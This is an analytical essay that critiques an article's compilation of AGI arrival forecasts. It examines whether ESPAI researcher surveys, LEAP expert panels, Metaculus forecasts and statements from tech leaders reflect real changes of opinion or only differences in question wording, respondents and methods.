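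Several surveys already assume part of the claim that AGI is "inevitable". ESPAI respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", which ruled out a war or a lasting ban on AI research. Grace and colleagues also fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, and this type of curve always approaches 100% eventually. It would do so even for someone who gave HLMI a 20% chance within 40 years and doubted that it would ever come. Even so, the combined curve for 2023 doesn't reach 90% until 2186, according to AI Impacts. LEAP's date of 2050 is explicitly conditional on AGI occurring, as Dilmegani himself notes.

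Surveys can also miss the people who most doubt their premise. Emerj quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, on why he would not respond to Müller and Bostrom's "biased questionnaire". Emerj concedes that its own respondents may have been more inclined than others to believe in the singularity, but says it can't tell whether they were.

Dilmegani argues that AGI is inevitable mainly because human intelligence is fixed while machine intelligence is growing, so machines will overtake people "unless there's some hard limit to their intelligence". This argument doesn't depend on surveys, and he attributes it to no particular expert. He concludes even more cautiously that AGI's arrival "still hinges on both technical breakthroughs and careful oversight".

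## Whether forecasters changed their minds after ChatGPT

A combined date for AGI can move earlier because forecasters revise their opinions, or because someone adds forecasters who already expected AGI sooner (a composition effect). Telling these apart requires asking similar people the same question at different times. The ESPAI comes closest to this, because AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in every round.

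| Survey | Participants | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years before ChatGPT, then fell by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059, and Grace and colleagues got 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The 2022 announcement also described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, since HLMI had been 45 years away and was now 37. But six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. Someone who sticks to a forecast of 2061 gets a year closer to it every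 year, so the calendar date is a better measure of changed opinion than the number of years left.

AI Impacts doesn't track the same people from one survey to the next, so a change in who answered could explain part of the 13-year shift. The most obvious change in respondents came in 2023, when it began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to respondents from the original two.

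Where respondents had studied mattered more. In 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Assuming the gap was about the same in 2022, it couldn't explain the shift even if nobody in the 2022 survey had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 survey had. The comparison with 2016 is less reliable. According to Dilmegani, Asian respondents to that survey put AGI 30 years away and North Americans 74, so a modest change in the proportions of the two groups could have hidden a real change of opinion between 2016 and 2022.

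About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this rate is typical or high for such a large mailing, and lists precautions against an unrepresentative sample, including payment, reminders and an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may still overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If this bias was the same in 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates from both surveys would be too early, but the difference between them would be about right. The comparison would be less reliable if ChatGPT changed which researchers replied, and comparing the demographics of respondents and non-respondents can't rule that out.

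The shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities and got a p-value of .0001. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years tend to give later dates, but in 2023 even they put the 50% year 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, and Dilmegani is right that this happened after ChatGPT's launch. It is harder to say how much of the change ChatGPT caused, because GPT-4, two widely publicised letters on AI safety and the first moves towards regulation also came between the two surveys. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that researchers' earlier estimates had been too pessimistic, for example about when AI would write simple Python code. Seeing one forecast fail is a good reason to revise others.

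### How large the change was

Whether forecasters changed their minds depends heavily on which question one looks at. Full automation of labour means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, while HLMI refers to every task. In 2023 the forecast dates for the two were almost 70 years apart, although one would expect them to be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume no major disruption to science, and that those asked about full automation first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

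The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is evidence that forecasters changed their minds. However, it had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so part of the 48-year shift may only reverse an unusually late result in 2022. From 2016 to 2023, the shifts for the two questions were closer in size, at 14 years for HLMI and 20 for full automation.

Researchers changed their minds much less about concrete tasks. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the 50% year moved one year earlier on average. It moved later for 11 of them. This must be partly because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which left little room for a 13-year shift.

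Dilmegani's entries for the ESPAI give only the HLMI date. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, found that other reports had also publicised this date far more than the one for full automation. He combined the answers to both questions and used the median of the respondents' probability curves instead of the mean, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% year is 26 years later than the one in Dilmegani's article, which comes from the same survey. Adamczewski has moderate confidence in combining the questions, but very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here. Because he reanalysed only one year's data, his result can't show whether opinion changed, but it shows how much the forecast dates depend on the method.

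In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking AI researchers for predictions at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. This is a good reason not to quote 2047 as a fact about AI, but a weaker reason not to compare it with 2060, because any false precision affects both numbers.

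AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests a further shift, but the announcement gives no year for HLMI. It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, as the 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Dilmegani's November 2026 text leaves out the 2024 survey. The results may have come too late for him to include, but the announcement is undated.

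### The chart's rise from 2045 to 2068

Dilmegani's chart plots scientist surveys, individuals' forecasts and prediction markets separately, with one weighted average for each year. He treats the scientists' points as one group's forecasts over time, writing that survey respondents "increasingly expect the singularity to occur earlier".

In May 2026 a reader called Ellis noticed that the points don't always go in that direction. The scientists' predicted date moved from 2045 in 2012 to 2068 in 2018, and Ellis asked what had made them more pessimistic. Ermut replied in September that researchers had probably become more cautious as they learned how hard general intelligence is. She wrote that by 2018 AI had improved quickly at narrow tasks but still lacked common sense and couldn't easily apply knowledge from one domain to another.

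A simpler explanation is that different people were answering different questions. The 2012 point comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, in which Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2018 point comes from Gruetzemacher, who asked about AI that could perform 99% of the tasks people are paid for at least as well as an average person. Reaching 99% of paid tasks should take longer than reaching most professions, so one person could have given both dates without changing their mind. Müller and Bostrom's median was also 2040, rather than the 2045 plotted for their survey. Dilmegani's entry for the survey has AGI probably emerging "between 2040 and 2050", and he seems to have plotted the middle of that range.

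Ermut's explanation also fits the neighbouring surveys badly. The article reports that researchers gave 2060 in the survey that Dilmegani dates to 2017, 2068 in 2018 and 2060 again in Zhang's 2019 survey. Under Ermut's explanation, researchers would have moved their forecast eight years later within a year, then moved it back by the next. The wording of the questions explains the difference more easily, because Zhang used a threshold of 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of 99%. AI Impacts also cautions that Zhang and colleagues changed many of the ESPAI questions, including the definition of HLMI.

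Researchers may well have grown more cautious about some things in those years. In 2022 they gave a later date for full automation, and they later gave more distant dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. But Dilmegani's article has no survey that asked similar people the same question in 2012 and 2018, and without one, the rise of 23 years isn't evidence that researchers changed their minds.

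### LEAP and the return to 2050

The newest survey in the article, LEAP's eighth wave from April and May 2026, could mislead readers in the same way. It gave 2050, while the 2023 ESPAI gave 2047, so it looks as if experts moved their forecasts later once the excitement over ChatGPT faded.

The two dates are for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than human workers. Judging by the definitions alone, LEAP's date should be earlier.

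Requiring most of the panel to agree that AGI exists makes LEAP's date later. It also means the experts were forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Even the people who write such questions can easily get them wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error involving a question of this type.

The panel also draws on a different population from AI Impacts, which invited only people who had published at a leading AI venue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), that wave's 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. If the eighth wave had a similar mix, fewer than a quarter of its 205 experts were computer scientists.

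LEAP's date is also conditional on AGI arriving, and the experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. Combining that with their median conditional date of 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

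LEAP has a like-for-like comparison, though not for AGI dates. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. (Dilmegani's figures for the whole wave add up to only 257, so he and the institute must be counting differently.) On average, the same people came to expect more from AI over those nine months, although a line from 2047 to 2050 would suggest the opposite. Most individuals changed little, and some lowered their forecasts.

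The experts may have changed their minds again since the survey. Their median forecast was that, at the end of 2026, the best model would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Metaculus users and company heads

Two versions of the article give dates from the same Metaculus questions and from many of the same people, so readers can compare the dates directly.

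| Forecast | May 2025 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 2026 | 2028 |
| Metaculus, adversarial Turing test | 2029 | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | 2030 | 2033 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2035 | 2028–29 |
| Sam Altman | 2035 | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 2026 | 2027 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2032 | 2045 |

In May 2025 Dilmegani wrote that participants answered the questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI "in 2020", but that is almost certainly the year the questions opened. The growing number of participants suggests this, and the November 2026 text dates the forecasts for the same questions to August 2026. Ermut also told Ellis that the earliest prediction-market figure in the article is from 2022, which couldn't be true if these forecasts were from 2020. The date matters because forecasts from 2020 would mean that Metaculus users already expected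 AGI by 2030 two years before ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT didn't bring their dates forward at all.

The forecasts of 2026 and 2030 therefore probably date from around early 2025, and Metaculus users have since moved to later dates. Most of this shift had happened by February 2026, when *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an issue of a small online publication, gave February 2028 for "weakly general" AI and July 2033 for "general" AI. Newcomers could explain some of the change, since the "general" question gained over 400 participants between the two versions. For "weakly general" AI, some delay was unavoidable, because by August a forecast of 2026 had only a few months left to come true. Neither version gives a forecast from before ChatGPT for these two questions, so the article can't show how Metaculus users reacted to ChatGPT. It does show that their forecasts moved later while Dilmegani's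 headline date moved earlier.

Hassabis is the clearest case of an individual who changed his mind, but the change is smaller than the table suggests. Dilmegani's 2035 meant "by 2035", and he describes Hassabis as "reiterating" a 50% chance by 2030 at Davos in January 2026, so Hassabis had evidently held that view for some time. Hassabis revised it between then and October, when he gave *The Wall Street Journal* the earlier date.

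Altman's date moved nine years earlier, from 2035 to 2026, mostly because the two dates refer to different things. Dilmegani derived 2035 from the phrase "a few thousand days" in a 2024 essay, where Altman was writing about superintelligence. The 2026 date is for an internal OpenAI system that Altman would call AGI by the company's own definition. Someone could expect both AGI in 2026 and superintelligence some years later. Amodei's date moved one year later, but more than a year had passed, so AGI was about as far away as before. Kurzweil's apparent delay of 13 years is probably an editing change. The May 2025 list gave 2045 as his previous date and 2032 as his date from 2024, and by November 2026 only the older date was left.

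These entries have a large effect on the list as a whole. The median date, using the middle of each range, moved from between 2033 and 2034 in May 2025 to 2029 in November 2026. Between the two versions, Dilmegani added Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, both with dates around 2028 to 2030. Leaving them out changes the November median by only half a year, so their addition is not the main reason for the change. But if Altman's entry had stayed at 2035, the median for the original 12 people would be between 2032 and 2033, only one year earlier than in May 2025. Eight of the 12 have the same date in both versions, and several of those dates rest on statements from 2024 or earlier, so readers cannot tell from the list whether these eight people have changed their minds.
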